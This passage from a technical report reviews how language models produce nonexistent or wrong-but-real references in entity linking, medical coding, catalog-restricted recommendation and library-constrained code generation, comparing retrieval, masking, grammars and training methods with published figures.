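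Asking separately raised overall F1 from 0.593 to 0.647 on French newspapers and from 0.488 to 0.556 on German ones. On French classical commentaries, where almost every name has an entry, it lowered F1 from 0.635 to 0.570 because the model rejected too many good candidates. Precision was 10% on English commentaries partly because so few names there lack an entry. At those rates, a text with 1,000 mentions would have 24 without an entry. The system would correctly label about 5 of them NIL (no entry) and wrongly label nearly 50 other mentions NIL.

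Santini and colleagues also tested a version of the system that linked any candidate whose search tool score passed a threshold, without using the language model. The scores correlated with whether the answer was right, with coefficients between 0.32 and 0.66. The shortcut helped on some newspapers, but on Italian music magazines it lowered F1 from 0.698 to 0.629. Santini and colleagues attribute this drop to obscure musicians and venues, for which the search tool could give wrong candidates high scores.

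Of the 100 errors examined, 59 were predicted entries with no meaningful relation to the right answer. Others were close, such as linking a mention of the French newspaper *L'Époque* (1865–1869) to a later paper of the same name (1937–1949). Another 18 predictions were correct but counted as errors, mostly because the annotators had marked a name as having no entry and Wikidata, the knowledge base, had since added one. Some apparent errors in such tests therefore come from an outdated answer key.

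### From titles to medical codes

Hospitals and insurers use codes for diagnoses, symptoms and procedures. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* describes a version of the International Classification of Diseases, tenth revision (ICD-10), with more than 74,000 codes. SNOMED CT is a large ontology, a structured vocabulary that also records how medical concepts are related.

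Codes are harder for a language model to generate correctly than titles, because the model has to recall them from memory, whereas a title often shares words with the text. When De Cao and colleagues trained a version of GENRE to write numerical identifiers instead of article titles, its accuracy on one dataset fell from 88.8% to 68.5%.

*Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of coding error. A Type I error is a code that does not exist (a fabrication, in this report's terms), and a Type II error is a valid code for a condition the patient does not have (a wrong-but-real reference).

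Yu's system uses neural models to propose ICD-10 codes, then checks the codes against a knowledge base. Its Type I error rate was zero, against 6% to 18% for the neural systems it was compared with. The check guarantees that there are no Type I errors, but the rules against Type II errors, such as looking for negated diagnoses, only reduce them. Yu reports a precision of 92% in the abstract and 88% in the introduction, so about one assigned code in ten was valid but wrong. The knowledge base held only 1,500 of about 78,000 codes, and the system cannot assign the rest.

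### Invented codes and wrong ones in SNOMED CT

Early tests of general-purpose models were discouraging. In 2024, Soroush and colleagues published *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* in *NEJM AI*. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues tested newer models on 68 hospital discharge summaries in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026). In one version, they marked each medical term in the text and asked the model for its SNOMED CT code. They reported what share of the codes did not exist and what share were correct. The rest were real codes that were wrong for the term.

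| Model | Right | Real but wrong | Nonexistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |

The models produced two to four times as many real but wrong codes as invented ones. Even replacing every invented code with the correct one would have left more than 40% of each model's codes wrong.

These figures probably overstate the errors. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding engine, and they used that engine to re-annotate the test set. A model could therefore lose credit for choosing a slightly broader or narrower concept than the engine did. Born and colleagues acknowledge the bias but argue that it matters less for counting nonexistent codes, because that only requires checking codes against the official list.

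The invented codes were most common for short abbreviations from blood tests, such as MCV (the average volume of red blood cells). GPT-5.2 sometimes answered with codes from LOINC, a different vocabulary for laboratory tests. One of these, 787-2, is a correct LOINC code for MCV, so a filter that accepts only SNOMED CT codes would discard an answer with the right meaning. Another LOINC code it gave for MCV refers to tumor size.

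### What retrieval changed

Born and colleagues then tried retrieval. For each medical term the model picked out, a search found the five SNOMED CT concepts with the most similar names, and the model had to select one. Nonexistent codes almost disappeared. GPT-5.2 produced none, and the two Claude models produced one each.

The effect on correctness is less clear. When the models found the terms themselves and supplied codes from memory, GPT-5.2's precision was 72.3%, 13.6% of its codes did not exist, and about 14% were real but wrong. With retrieval, every code existed, but precision fell to 15.6%, so about 84% were real but wrong. Precision also fell for both Claude models, to about 20%. If these figures are taken at face value, retrieval replaced a modest number of fabricated codes with many more that were real but wrong.

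But another measure, which compares the stretches of text that the model and the answer key assign to each code, moved in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2's score on it rose from 5.4% to 11.7%. GPT-5.2's recall without retrieval (45.0%) was also higher than its accuracy when Born and colleagues had marked the terms for it (29.8%), which is hard to explain if both figures count only correct codes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that retrieval removed invented codes, but weak evidence about how many of the replacements were wrong.

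The search may have caused some of the errors. It looked up each term without the surrounding text, which is a poor way to interpret an abbreviation such as MCH. If none of the five results was right, a model that had to select one would give a wrong code.

Retrieval worked better in a smaller task. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 437 clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese. The task was to choose a code from the second edition of the International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2), which has about 1,300 categories. The models received at least 10 search results and could leave the answer empty.

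GPT-4o scored an F1 of 0.43 without the search results and between 0.70 and 0.74 with them. The best model, GPT-4.5, reached 0.87. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), a preprint of the same study, reports that invented codes fell almost to zero for most models, although overconfident choices remained a concern. F1 reflects both wrong codes and missed answers, so it does not show what share of the codes were valid but wrong. The improvement does mean that retrieval here produced more right answers, rather than only replacing one kind of error with another.

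Much of that improvement came from the search engine. Taking its first result scored 0.80, better than GPT-4o did after reading the results. Of the 33 models, 28 did better than the first result, by at most 0.07. Even when de Almeida and colleagues counted only cases where a suitable code was among the results, the best F1 was 0.89.

Training is an alternative to restriction. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on synthetic patient records, raising its F1 for exact ICD-10 codes from 0.18 to 0.70. The trained model scored 0.86 on broad diagnosis categories, which suggests that many of its remaining errors had the right category but the wrong detail. F1 doesn't distinguish invented codes from valid but wrong ones, so the scores don't show whether training also made the model less likely to invent codes. The test records were also synthetic.

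### Why a valid wrong code is harder to notice

Software can detect an invented code without understanding the patient's record. This is especially easy with SNOMED CT, because the last digit of each identifier is a check digit computed from the others. In Born and colleagues' tests without retrieval, 96% to 99% of the distinct nonexistent codes broke a formatting rule, nearly always because the check digit was wrong. A program could have rejected these codes without a copy of the official list.

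A valid code passes all such checks. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes a case in which the right ICD-10 code was R79.9, for an unspecified abnormal finding of blood chemistry. The model gave R78.71, for an abnormal level of lead in the blood. R78.71 is a real code and also concerns an abnormal blood test, so it would look plausible to someone who glanced at the record. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have to check the laboratory results and see that none showed a high lead level. If the reviewer missed it, the patient's record would contain a specific finding that no test supported.

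The same paper reports that a model misread a hemoglobin result as hemoglobin A1c, a test used for diabetes, and assigned a diabetes code. The code was valid, and the chart contained a hemoglobin test, so a quick search for "hemoglobin" would have seemed to confirm the code.

The description of even a familiar complaint may not be enough to choose the right code. De Almeida and colleagues list four ICPC-2 codes for "chest pain". K01 is for pain related to the heart, L04 for pain from muscles or bones, R01 for pain related to breathing, and A11 for unspecified pain. Only the rest of the record can show which one is right.

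Human review may miss many of these mistakes. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency* cites error rates of up to 20% for manual coding. When an unrestricted model invents a code, a lookup can flag the item for human review. If retrieval gives the same item a plausible valid code, nothing flags it.

One alternative is to show the model the codes neighboring its choice and let it choose again. Related codes share a branch of the ICD-10 hierarchy, and *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* found that most near misses occur at the last two levels. In one case, this second step led the model to switch to M25.562, the code for pain in the left knee. But the step cannot recover a correct code outside the branch it examines. For example, a check confined to codes beginning with R78 would never offer R79.9 in place of the code for lead in the blood.

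### Steering summaries with an ontology

Codes are short and have an official list, but a clinical summary is free text. *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries* (Mehenni and Zouaq, 2024) uses SNOMED CT to influence the wording of summaries without forbidding any outputs. The system asks a model to summarize the information in a patient's notes about one concept at a time, such as "electrocardiogram". It generates several possible continuations and scores them every ten tokens. A continuation scores higher if it mentions concepts that SNOMED CT relates to the topic, or if it shares word pairs with the notes.

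They measured how well the notes support the generated statements (groundedness) using a separate language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

| Generation method | Phi-3 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Diverse beam search | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Beam search steered by the ontology | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both models gained 0.07 over simple generation. Part of that came from ordinary beam search, and steering added the remaining 0.05 for Phi-3 and 0.03 for Zephyr. Some of steering's gain may have little to do with the ontology, because the method also rewards overlap with the notes, and the judge compares the output with the same notes. Mehenni and Zouaq used no human assessors and caution that the judging model had no medical training.

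They also measured what share of the medical concepts in longer hospital summaries were absent from the notes. With their full method, the share fell from 45.7% to 38.0% for Phi-3 and from 45.4% to 43.8% for Zephyr. Some of these concepts may have been in the notes, since the program that identified concepts could have missed them there. But the program tags only concepts in SNOMED CT, so a list of valid medical concepts would have allowed all of them.

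## Recommendations limited to a catalog

Replacing an invented medical code with a valid one helps only if the new code fits the patient, and few codes do. But a customer looking for a toy may be happy with any of several products, so if a language model invents a toy and the system substitutes a similar one from the catalog, the answer may really have improved. Having several acceptable answers also makes errors harder to count, because nobody has a complete list of what each customer would have liked.

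Researchers mostly use two measures. The out-of-catalog rate (OOD@10) is the share of recommended items, in lists of ten, that are missing from the catalog. It can overstate fabrication because it also counts real products that the shop doesn't sell. For the hit rate (HR@10), researchers hide the last item in each customer's purchase history, ask for ten recommendations based on the earlier items, and report the share of customers whose list contains the hidden item.

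### Three designs with the same base model

Liao and colleagues built three recommenders, which they call RecLM, from Llama 3 8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. They trained the model to write a start marker before each recommendation and an end marker after it. The model writes freely outside the markers. The three designs differ in what happens between them.

- **Nearest-item retrieval.** The system takes the model's internal state at the start marker, converts it to a list of numbers, and finds the product whose own list of numbers matches best. It then inserts that product's title, so the model never writes the title itself.
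- **Constrained titles.** The model writes a title under a prefix tree of the catalog. A second model shortens the original titles beforehand. Its training rewards short titles that still distinguish a product from the three most similar ones.
- **Learned item codes.** Each product gets a sequence of four codes, each from a set of 256. The model writes the codes under a prefix tree, and a lookup turns them back into a product. There are about 4.3 billion possible sequences and at most 49,985 products, so nearly every sequence is meaningless without the restriction.

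The catalogs came from the game store Steam (11,726 items) and from Amazon's movies (34,452) and toys (49,985), with 10,000 users for each. None of the three designs recommended anything outside the catalog, but their hit rates differed, and constrained titles beat retrieval on every catalog. Liao and colleagues suggest that retrieval loses accuracy when it converts the model's state into a search, whereas a model writing a title can use, at each word, everything it has learned about the user.

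### Writing freely, then finding the nearest item

*A Bi-Step Grounding Paradigm for Large Language Models in Recommendation Systems* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes BIGRec, a system that lets a fine-tuned model write any title, including one that doesn't exist. BIGRec then represents the generated title and every catalog item as lists of numbers and ranks the catalog items by their distance from the generated title. The paper gives "Iron Man (Sichuan dialect)" as an example of a title that might suit a viewer but must be replaced with an actual movie.

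Some catalog item is always the nearest, however far away it is. Bao and colleagues describe no cutoff beyond which BIGRec would return no match, so its out-of-catalog rate is zero by construction.

That zero is weak evidence of quality. Using a model with no recommendation training, BIGRec had a hit rate of 0.0120 on a set of movie ratings. Recommending the most popular movies to everyone scored 0.0244. After training on 1,024 examples, BIGRec reached 0.0366. Both versions recommended only real movies.

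The mapping step can also add information that was not in the generated title. When Bao and colleagues combined the distances with scores from a conventional recommender, the hit rate rose from 0.0366 to 0.0813. The conventional recommender alone scored 0.0761, so much of the combined system's success came from its scores.

Liao and colleagues included their own version of BIGRec in their comparison. They also included SASRec, a conventional recommender that scores catalog items directly, and PALR, a fine-tuned language model that writes titles with no restriction.

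| System | Steam | Movies | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecLM, retrieval | 0.0600 | 0.1145 | 0.0596 |
| RecLM, constrained titles | 0.0868 | 0.1467 | 0.0657 |
| RecLM, item codes | 0.0733 | 0.1700 | 0.0714 |
| BIGRec | 0.0396 | 0.0861 | 0.0405 |
| SASRec | 0.0694 | 0.1510 | 0.0589 |
| PALR, unrestricted | 0.0739 | 0.1335 | 0.0438 |

PALR had a higher hit rate than BIGRec on all three catalogs, although 37% of its toy recommendations were not in the catalog.

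### What the mask did to the hit rate

Those systems differ in many ways besides the restriction, so isolating its effect requires comparing the same model with and without the mask. Liao and colleagues report this comparison for both the released Llama 3 8B and a version they fine-tuned on purchase histories.

| Catalog | Model | Out of catalog, free | Out of catalog, masked | Hit rate, free | Hit rate, masked |
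|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Untuned | 15.26% | 2.59% | 0.0230 | 0.0261 |
| Movies | Untuned | 52.52% | 11.91% | 0.0049 | 0.0246 |
| Toys | Untuned | 90.99% | 4.16% | 0.0039 | 0.0354 |
| Steam | Fine-tuned | 1.75% | 0% | 0.0731 | 0.0749 |
| Movies | Fine-tuned | 17.48% | 0% | 0.1331 | 0.1400 |
| Toys | Fine-tuned | 35.85% | 0% | 0.0400 | 0.0581 |

The untuned model still names some products outside the catalog because the mask switches on only after the start marker, which this model is prompted to write but often doesn't. In a separate test that placed the request between two math problems, it wrote exactly ten markers in only 40% of its toy lists.

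On toys, the mask raised the untuned model's hit rate ninefold. The masked model's lists included the hidden toy 3.54% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for ten toys picked at random from the catalog, so the replacements were far from arbitrary. The model had captured some information about each customer's preferences, but without the mask it rarely wrote the title of a product in the catalog.

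The gain on Steam was much smaller, from 230 hits to 261 among 10,000 users. Most of the untuned model's Steam recommendations were already in the catalog, so the mask replaced fewer of them.

Dividing the hits by the number of catalog items in each list helps explain the difference. Assuming every list had ten entries, toy lists contained an average of 0.9 catalog items without the mask and 9.6 with it. The chance that any one of those items was the hidden toy was 0.43% without the mask and 0.37% with it. On Steam, the chance was 0.27% in both cases. In these two catalogs, the mask gave the model more valid attempts, each about as likely to match the hidden item as before. On movies, the chance per attempt also rose, from 0.10% to 0.28%.

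The mask used by Liao and colleagues also prevents the model from recommending the same item twice, which accounts for part of the fine-tuned model's gain. Without the mask, 34.57% of that model's toy recommendations and 39.26% of its movie recommendations were repeats. Removing repeats frees places for other products, which raises the hit rate even if every repeated item was real.

*Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* gives a comparison without this complication, because its mask permits repeats. With the same fine-tuned weights, the mask cut the out-of-catalog rate on a movie dataset from 2.08% to zero, while repeats rose from 3.12% to 4.86%. The hit rate barely changed, from 7.47% to 7.43%, but the mask had little room to improve it because so few recommendations had been outside the catalog.

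The same paper found a larger effect from the wording of the catalog. The movies come from MovieLens, which stores titles in the form "Matrix, The (1999)". Moving "The" to the front made 18.4% of the titles start with the same token. Models trained and masked with the original titles had a hit rate of 12.47%, against 10.67% with the rearranged ones. The shared first token may have made early token choices under the mask less informative, but the rewording also changed the training text.

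### Why a miss may still be a good recommendation

The hidden item is only what a customer happened to choose next. A list of ten toys that a child would enjoy scores zero if the parents bought a different toy. They may never have seen the ten on the list, or may have bought one of them elsewhere. In the best RecLM result, 0.1700 on movies, 83% of users had no hit, but that doesn't mean 83% of the lists were bad.

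Training can build in the same assumption. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) points out that when only the hidden item earns a reward, nearly everything else a model suggests counts as equally wrong. *Improving LLM-based Recommendation with Self-Hard Negatives from Intermediate Layers* (2026) tries to correct this by reducing the penalty on items a conventional recommender predicts the user would like.

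The hit rate is therefore useful for comparing systems on the same data, but it doesn't measure how many of the mask's replacements were real but wrong. On toys, the mask brought roughly 87,000 more of the untuned model's 100,000 recommendations into the catalog and produced 315 more hits. The rest surely included both suitable and unsuitable products. Sorting them would require asking customers or observing their behavior, and Liao and colleagues recommend both user studies and live tests.

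### What training under the mask teaches

The constrained-title version of RecLM also uses the catalog during training, through what Liao and colleagues call a scope-mask loss. A loss is the number that training tries to reduce. Let z(t) be the model's score for token t before it converts scores to probabilities, let y be the next token of the correct title, and let A be the set of tokens that the prefix tree allows. At this position,

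masked loss = −log [ exp(z(y)) / sum of exp(z(t)) over all t in A ]

Tokens outside A do not appear in the formula. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient, which determines how training changes each score. Let p(t) be the ordinary probability of t and q(t) its probability after masking.

| Token | Gradient, ordinary loss | Gradient, masked loss |
|---|---|---|
| The correct token y | p(y) − 1 | q(y) − 1 |
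| Another allowed token | p(t) | q(t) |
| A forbidden token | p(t) | 0 |

Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient, so the ordinary loss lowers the score of every forbidden token, especially those to which the model assigns the highest probability. The masked loss does not push these scores up or down.

The shop with three products in stock is an extreme case. After "soccer", the model gave "shoes" a probability of 0.9 and "gloves" 0.1, but the catalog allowed only "gloves". Suppose the model now trains on a sale of the soccer gloves. The ordinary loss is −log 0.1 = 2.30, so training raises the probability of "gloves" and lowers that of "shoes". Under the masked loss, "gloves" is the only permitted token, so its probability is already 1, the loss is zero, and the model's scores don't change. The model could train on thousands of glove sales without learning at this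 position that the shop has no soccer shoes.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *MSL*, use essentially the same loss and show exactly what it leaves out. Written with feasible mass α, the share of probability on allowed tokens, their decomposition is

ordinary loss = −log α + masked loss

The first term falls when the model moves probability from forbidden tokens to allowed ones, and the second falls when it gives the correct token more probability relative to the other allowed ones. Training with only the second term doesn't reward the model for putting more probability on allowed tokens.

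Wang and colleagues drop the first term because they found that it dominated training and slowed the model in learning to rank real items. They also argue that penalizing nonexistent titles can mislead a recommender, since a fan of the first Iron Man movie might well enjoy an "Iron Man 4" even though no such film exists. Their method improved NDCG@10, a measure that gives more credit for placing the hidden item near the top, by an average of 42.24%. They acknowledge that the method might increase hallucination, so they rely on constrained decoding to deal with it.

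In RecLM, adding the masked loss had a smaller effect. The hit rate fell from 0.0749 to 0.0746 on Steam, but rose from 0.1400 to 0.1443 on movies and from 0.0581 to 0.0605 on toys. The masked loss helped more when the catalog changed. A model trained on toys and then restricted to the movie catalog scored 0.0953 with it and 0.0743 without it. This fits the derivation, because a model trained to choose between permitted items learns something it can use with another list.

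Because all tokens share the same weights, this training could still raise or lower the scores of forbidden tokens. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* also uses a modified loss that keeps the full vocabulary wherever only one continuation is valid. After "soccer", this loss would penalize the model for assigning probability to "shoes".

Rerunning these models without the restriction would settle what they learned. Neither Liao and colleagues nor *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* reports such a test for a model trained with the masked loss. Both papers' unrestricted results come from models trained before the researchers added that loss. The claim that training with this loss leaves the tendency to name nonexistent products intact is therefore a prediction from the mathematics that neither paper tests.

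### Training that penalizes invalid items

A developer could do the opposite and punish a model for naming products that don't exist. *Logit Space Constrained Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, though its title might suggest otherwise. One prompt names a real item and asks whether the user will like it, and a second asks whether the user will dislike it. Deng and colleagues count it as a hallucination if the model gives the same answer to both. Their method, LCFT, trains the model to make its probabilities for the two prompts as different as possible.

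In one example, an ordinarily fine-tuned model answered "No" when asked whether a user would like *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, and "No" again when asked whether the user would dislike it. After LCFT, the second answer became "Yes". With 16 training examples, LCFT raised AUC, the probability that a model ranks a liked item above a disliked one, from 0.6724 to 0.7013 on a movie dataset. LCFT may therefore produce more consistent opinions about real movies, but its results don't include how often the model recommends movies outside the catalog.

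Lu, Lian and colleagues (2024) penalize invalid items in *Aligning Large Language Models for Controllable Recommendations*. They first train a model on example lists and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards or punishes the model's own outputs. An item scores −1 if it does not exist, repeats an earlier recommendation, appears in the user's history or exceeds the requested number.

Liao and colleagues ran this model, CtrlRec, without a mask. On toys, 7.80% of its recommendations were outside the catalog, compared with 37.00% for PALR. On movies the rates were 8.13% and 14.85%, while on Steam they were nearly equal, at 2.40% and 2.46%. CtrlRec also trained on more kinds of instructions than PALR, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that training can reduce invalid recommendations without a filter.

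The reduction does not show that the model has learned to decline when it lacks knowledge, since it may have memorized more of the catalog. Testing it on an unfamiliar catalog, with the option to decline, would distinguish these explanations.

Evidence is mixed on whether systems that use item codes generate valid ones when their output is unrestricted. *One Model, Two Markets* (2026) reports that every code sequence its model generated for an advertisement matched a real item, on four datasets and without a prefix tree. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, found that reinforcement learning significantly increased the number of codes with no matching video, so the developers added a reward for valid codes. Training a model to make better recommendations can evidently make it worse at naming things that exist, unless the training also rewards validity.

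### Stated confidence in unrestricted models

If a model could tell when it was leaving the catalog, a developer could drop its doubtful recommendations instead of forcing them to match catalog entries. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence could identify those recommendations. Four models with no recommendation training saw 30 past choices from each of about 300 users per catalog. They recommended ten more items for each user and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The catalogs contained 62,423 movies from MovieLens, 150,346 businesses from the review site Yelp and 890,874 toys from Amazon.

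| Model | MovieLens | Yelp | Amazon toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | 11.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 12.9% | 53.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.7% | 38.7% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 50.6% |

The rate of out-of-catalog recommendations varied much more between catalogs than between most of the models. Ravikumar suspects memorization is the reason, since movie titles appear all over the web while most toy listings appear on few pages outside shops. An allowed list prevents many more of these errors in a toy shop than in a movie recommender, which makes few of them.

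The models' confidence barely changed with these differences. Across the twelve combinations of model and catalog, average confidence ranged only from 67 to 86, while the share of recommendations in the catalog ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. All four models were underconfident about movies and overconfident about toys. Each model's confidence seemed to stay near the same level across catalogs, about 73 for Claude and 85 for Mistral.

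Ravikumar then tried to filter the lists by confidence, using a separate group of users to find thresholds that would keep between 80% and 95% of the valid recommendations. Across 48 combinations of model, catalog and threshold, filtering lowered the out-of-catalog rate by a median of 0.02 percentage points and at most 1.65. In 18 of the combinations, the rate rose slightly. With the 90% setting, Mistral's rate on toys rose from 49.3% to 49.6%.

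This is probably because the models were rating how well an item suited the user, not whether the catalog contained it. A prompt that drew attention to the catalog cut Llama's out-of-catalog rate on Yelp from 12.9% to 1.5%, far more than any threshold did. The same prompt lowered Claude's average confidence from 67.2 to 53.0, even though more of its recommendations were valid. A model's internal states might provide a better signal than its stated confidence.

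### How title matching can hide invented products

All of these rates depend on how generated titles are matched to the catalog. Exact comparison is too strict, because a model may write "Se7en" where the catalog has "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)". Exact comparison recognized only 49.6% of the items that a human annotator could find in the catalogs.

Researchers therefore often use a looser rule, which compares the sets of words in two titles and counts them as a match if they score at least 90 out of 100. Two titles score 100 whenever one contains all the words of the other. If a catalog had an entry that read only "Wooden Train", an invented "Deluxe Wooden Train Station with Lights" would count as a match. In a catalog of 890,874 toys, some with short or cut-off titles, there are many chances for false matches like this.

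Ravikumar labeled a set of Amazon titles by hand and found that 48.9% were in the catalog, while this loose rule counted 93.8%. Using the rule would have lowered the measured out-of-catalog rate from 51.1% to 6.2% with no change to the model or its output.

The F1 score, a common measure of a matcher's quality, does little to reveal this. The loose rule scored 0.857 over all three catalogs, and a rule that counted every title as valid scored 0.782. Ravikumar instead chose a matcher by how closely its overall rate agreed with the annotator's, and selected Claude Sonnet 4.6, which picked from eight possible catalog entries or answered that none matched. It misjudged about 22% of the Amazon titles, but its errors in the two directions nearly canceled, so its rate was within 1.3 percentage points of the human one. The labels came from one person and covered only 78 Amazon titles, so the exact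 figures are uncertain, but the gap between 93.8% and 48.9% is too large for that to explain.

The same mistake can happen in a shop. If the system uses the loose rule to link generated titles to product pages, a customer who reads a description of the station with lights may click through to a plain wooden train. Software that checks the link will find a real product. BIGRec is looser still, because its nearest-item search matches every title the model can produce to a catalog item. In either system, a developer who wants to measure how often the model invents products has to save each generated title before the mapping.

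The toy catalog used by Liao and colleagues had 49,985 items, so many real toys must have been missing from it. Some of the 90.99% of the untuned model's recommendations that fell outside the catalog were therefore probably real products, and the share of toys it invented outright could be considerably lower.

### When a substitute is good enough

Lu and colleagues distinguish requests by how much the user specifies. Some users give only their history and want anything they would enjoy. Others add a condition on each item, such as that it must or must not be an action movie, or on the whole list, such as a limit on the share from one category.

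When the user hasn't stated a condition the product must meet, replacing an invented product with a real one can fully fix the fabrication. If the model invents a puzzle for a child who likes puzzles and the system substitutes a real one of similar difficulty, the family loses nothing, because the invented puzzle only described what might suit them and many real products can fit that description.

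A prefix tree of titles contains no categories, so it cannot stop a model from recommending an action movie to someone who asked for none. Nearest-item search has a similar weakness, because a title can resemble the generated one in most respects and still break the user's condition. The system has to check the condition separately. Lu and colleagues do this in their tests by measuring what share of each list belongs to the requested category.

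Substitution fails when the customer wants one particular thing. If someone asks for *Iron Man* dubbed in the Sichuan dialect, the standard version is a real product but the wrong answer. The same goes for a missing piece of a train set or the next volume of a series. If the catalog lacks the item, the right response is that the shop doesn't have it. An ordinary lookup can establish this, provided the system treats the request as specific rather than as a hint about the customer's taste.

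A shop could still offer an alternative, as long as it says so: "We don't have that version, but we do have this one." BIGRec's design would make this fairly easy, because the model generates a title before the system picks a replacement, so the shop could show both. A mask applied during generation leaves no record of the original title unless the developer also runs the model without the mask.

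Even then, the system must tell apart similar titles that name different products. The Claude-based matcher made most of its mistakes on numbered and sized variants of the same product. For a shopper replacing a part, the closest title in the catalog may be for a size that doesn't fit.

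## Code limited to functions and packages that exist

A programmer often needs a specific function, and a similar one won't do. If a model invents a function, the program stops with an error, but if the model picks a real function that does the wrong thing, the program may run and give a wrong result. Researchers can tell these outcomes apart by running the code and testing whether it does what the user asked.

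### A grammar built from documentation

Python programs take many of their functions from libraries, which are collections of other people's code distributed as packages. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from using library features that don't exist. They used a grammar, a set of rules for which text may follow which, because a prefix tree can hold a catalog but not every possible program.

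A script reads the documentation stored inside each library, turns every function's name and parameters into a rule, and combines these rules with Python's own into a grammar. The model can write freely, including explanations in English, until it writes a library's name or usual abbreviation, such as `np` for NumPy. After `np.`, the grammar allows only names from NumPy's documentation. After `import`, it allows only modules that come with Python or are already installed.

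The grammar allows some invented features because the software that applies it cannot keep track of earlier lines. In one example, a program imports `CountVectorizer`, a tool for counting words, directly by name, and the model then passes it an invented parameter, `punctuation_pattern`. The grammar allows the call because it does not start with the library's name.

The grammar can also reject correct code. For example, TensorFlow, a machine learning library, has a number type called `tf.int32`, but the grammar marks it as an error because the documentation that the script reads doesn't define it.

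### Results on three benchmarks

Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested the grammar with three small open models (Gemma2 2B, IBM's Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B). They took problems from three benchmarks that require libraries and test the finished code. DS-1000 has 1,000 data science problems across 7 libraries, Odex has 945 problems across 79 libraries, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 problems across 139 libraries.

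The table gives percentages without and with the grammar. A program counts as using a nonexistent feature if it stops with a Python error for a missing module, a failed import, a missing attribute, or an argument of the wrong name or type.

| Benchmark | Model | Nonexistent features | Code that runs | Code that passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Gemma2 2B | 10.4 → 12.6 | 47.2 → 46.2 | 5.9 → 6.3 |
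| DS-1000 | Granite 3B | 10.4 → 6.7 | 33.6 → 36.3 | 8.9 → 6.5 |
| DS-1000 | Qwen3 8B | 6.7 → 6.6 | 70.1 → 61.5 | 34.2 → 29.9 |
| Odex | Gemma2 2B | 5.4 → 4.8 | 49.4 → 41.7 | 23.5 → 20.8 |
| Odex | Granite 3B | 8.9 → 8.2 | 46.3 → 45.9 | 18.0 → 18.6 |
| Odex | Qwen3 8B | 6.0 → 4.4 | 57.1 → 50.0 | 33.2 → 28.3 |
| BigCodeBench | Gemma2 2B | 22.2 → 18.1 | 50.6 → 56.3 | 10.0 → 11.5 |
| BigCodeBench | Granite 3B | 18.4 → 21.2 | 58.1 → 54.2 | 16.0 → 12.7 |
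| BigCodeBench | Qwen3 8B | 7.6 → 8.2 | 76.0 → 75.4 | 40.9 → 38.5 |

The rate of nonexistent features fell in six of the nine comparisons, rose in three, and never came close to zero. The share of programs that passed the tests fell in six comparisons. Qwen3 8B, the strongest of the three models, did worse on all three benchmarks. Each model answered each problem once with some randomness, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

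The effect is weak partly because the grammar can catch only a small share of these errors. Miranda-Pena and colleagues examined 200 of them from each benchmark by hand, using output from Granite 3B and three larger models. They judged that a grammar could catch 18% of the errors on DS-1000, 10.5% on Odex and 7% on BigCodeBench. Many of the others depended on what kind of data a variable held at that point in the program. On Odex and BigCodeBench, more than a third came from unclear task descriptions, which left the model to guess what form of data the tests would use. Some of the "nonexistent features" in the table are therefore not fabrications.

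If the 18% also holds for Qwen3 8B, a perfect grammar could have prevented errors in about 12 of its 1,000 DS-1000 programs. In the experiment, 43 fewer programs passed the tests, and the share that failed to run for reasons other than a nonexistent feature rose from 23.2% to 31.9%.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues suggest two causes for the lost passes. The documentation is incomplete, so the grammar can block correct code. Even if the grammar allows a correct alternative, the model may give it very little probability, and masking can then lead to a different output, as it did with the soccer gloves.

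### The horizontal stem plot

One task asked for a stem plot, a chart that draws a line from a baseline to each data point. The instructions were to "set the orientation to be horizontal". Without the grammar, the model wrote this call to Matplotlib, a Python plotting library:

`plt.stem(x, y, use_line_collection=True)`

Miranda-Pena and colleagues classify `use_line_collection` as an imaginary parameter. With the grammar, the model wrote:

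`plt.stem(x, y, linefmt='C0-', markerfmt='o', basefmt='C0-')`

All three new parameters exist, but they set the style of the lines, markers and baseline and don't change the plot's orientation. The task needed `orientation='horizontal'`, which is listed in the Matplotlib documentation. The default is vertical, so the constrained model's code draws a vertical plot. The grammar replaced a parameter that caused an error with real parameters that don't do what the user asked.

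The "imaginary" parameter, `use_line_collection`, also existed in earlier versions of Matplotlib. One older documentation page lists it without `orientation`, and another page lists both. The developers deprecated `use_line_collection` in version 3.6, and *API Changes for 3.8.0* lists `use_line_collection=False` under removals.

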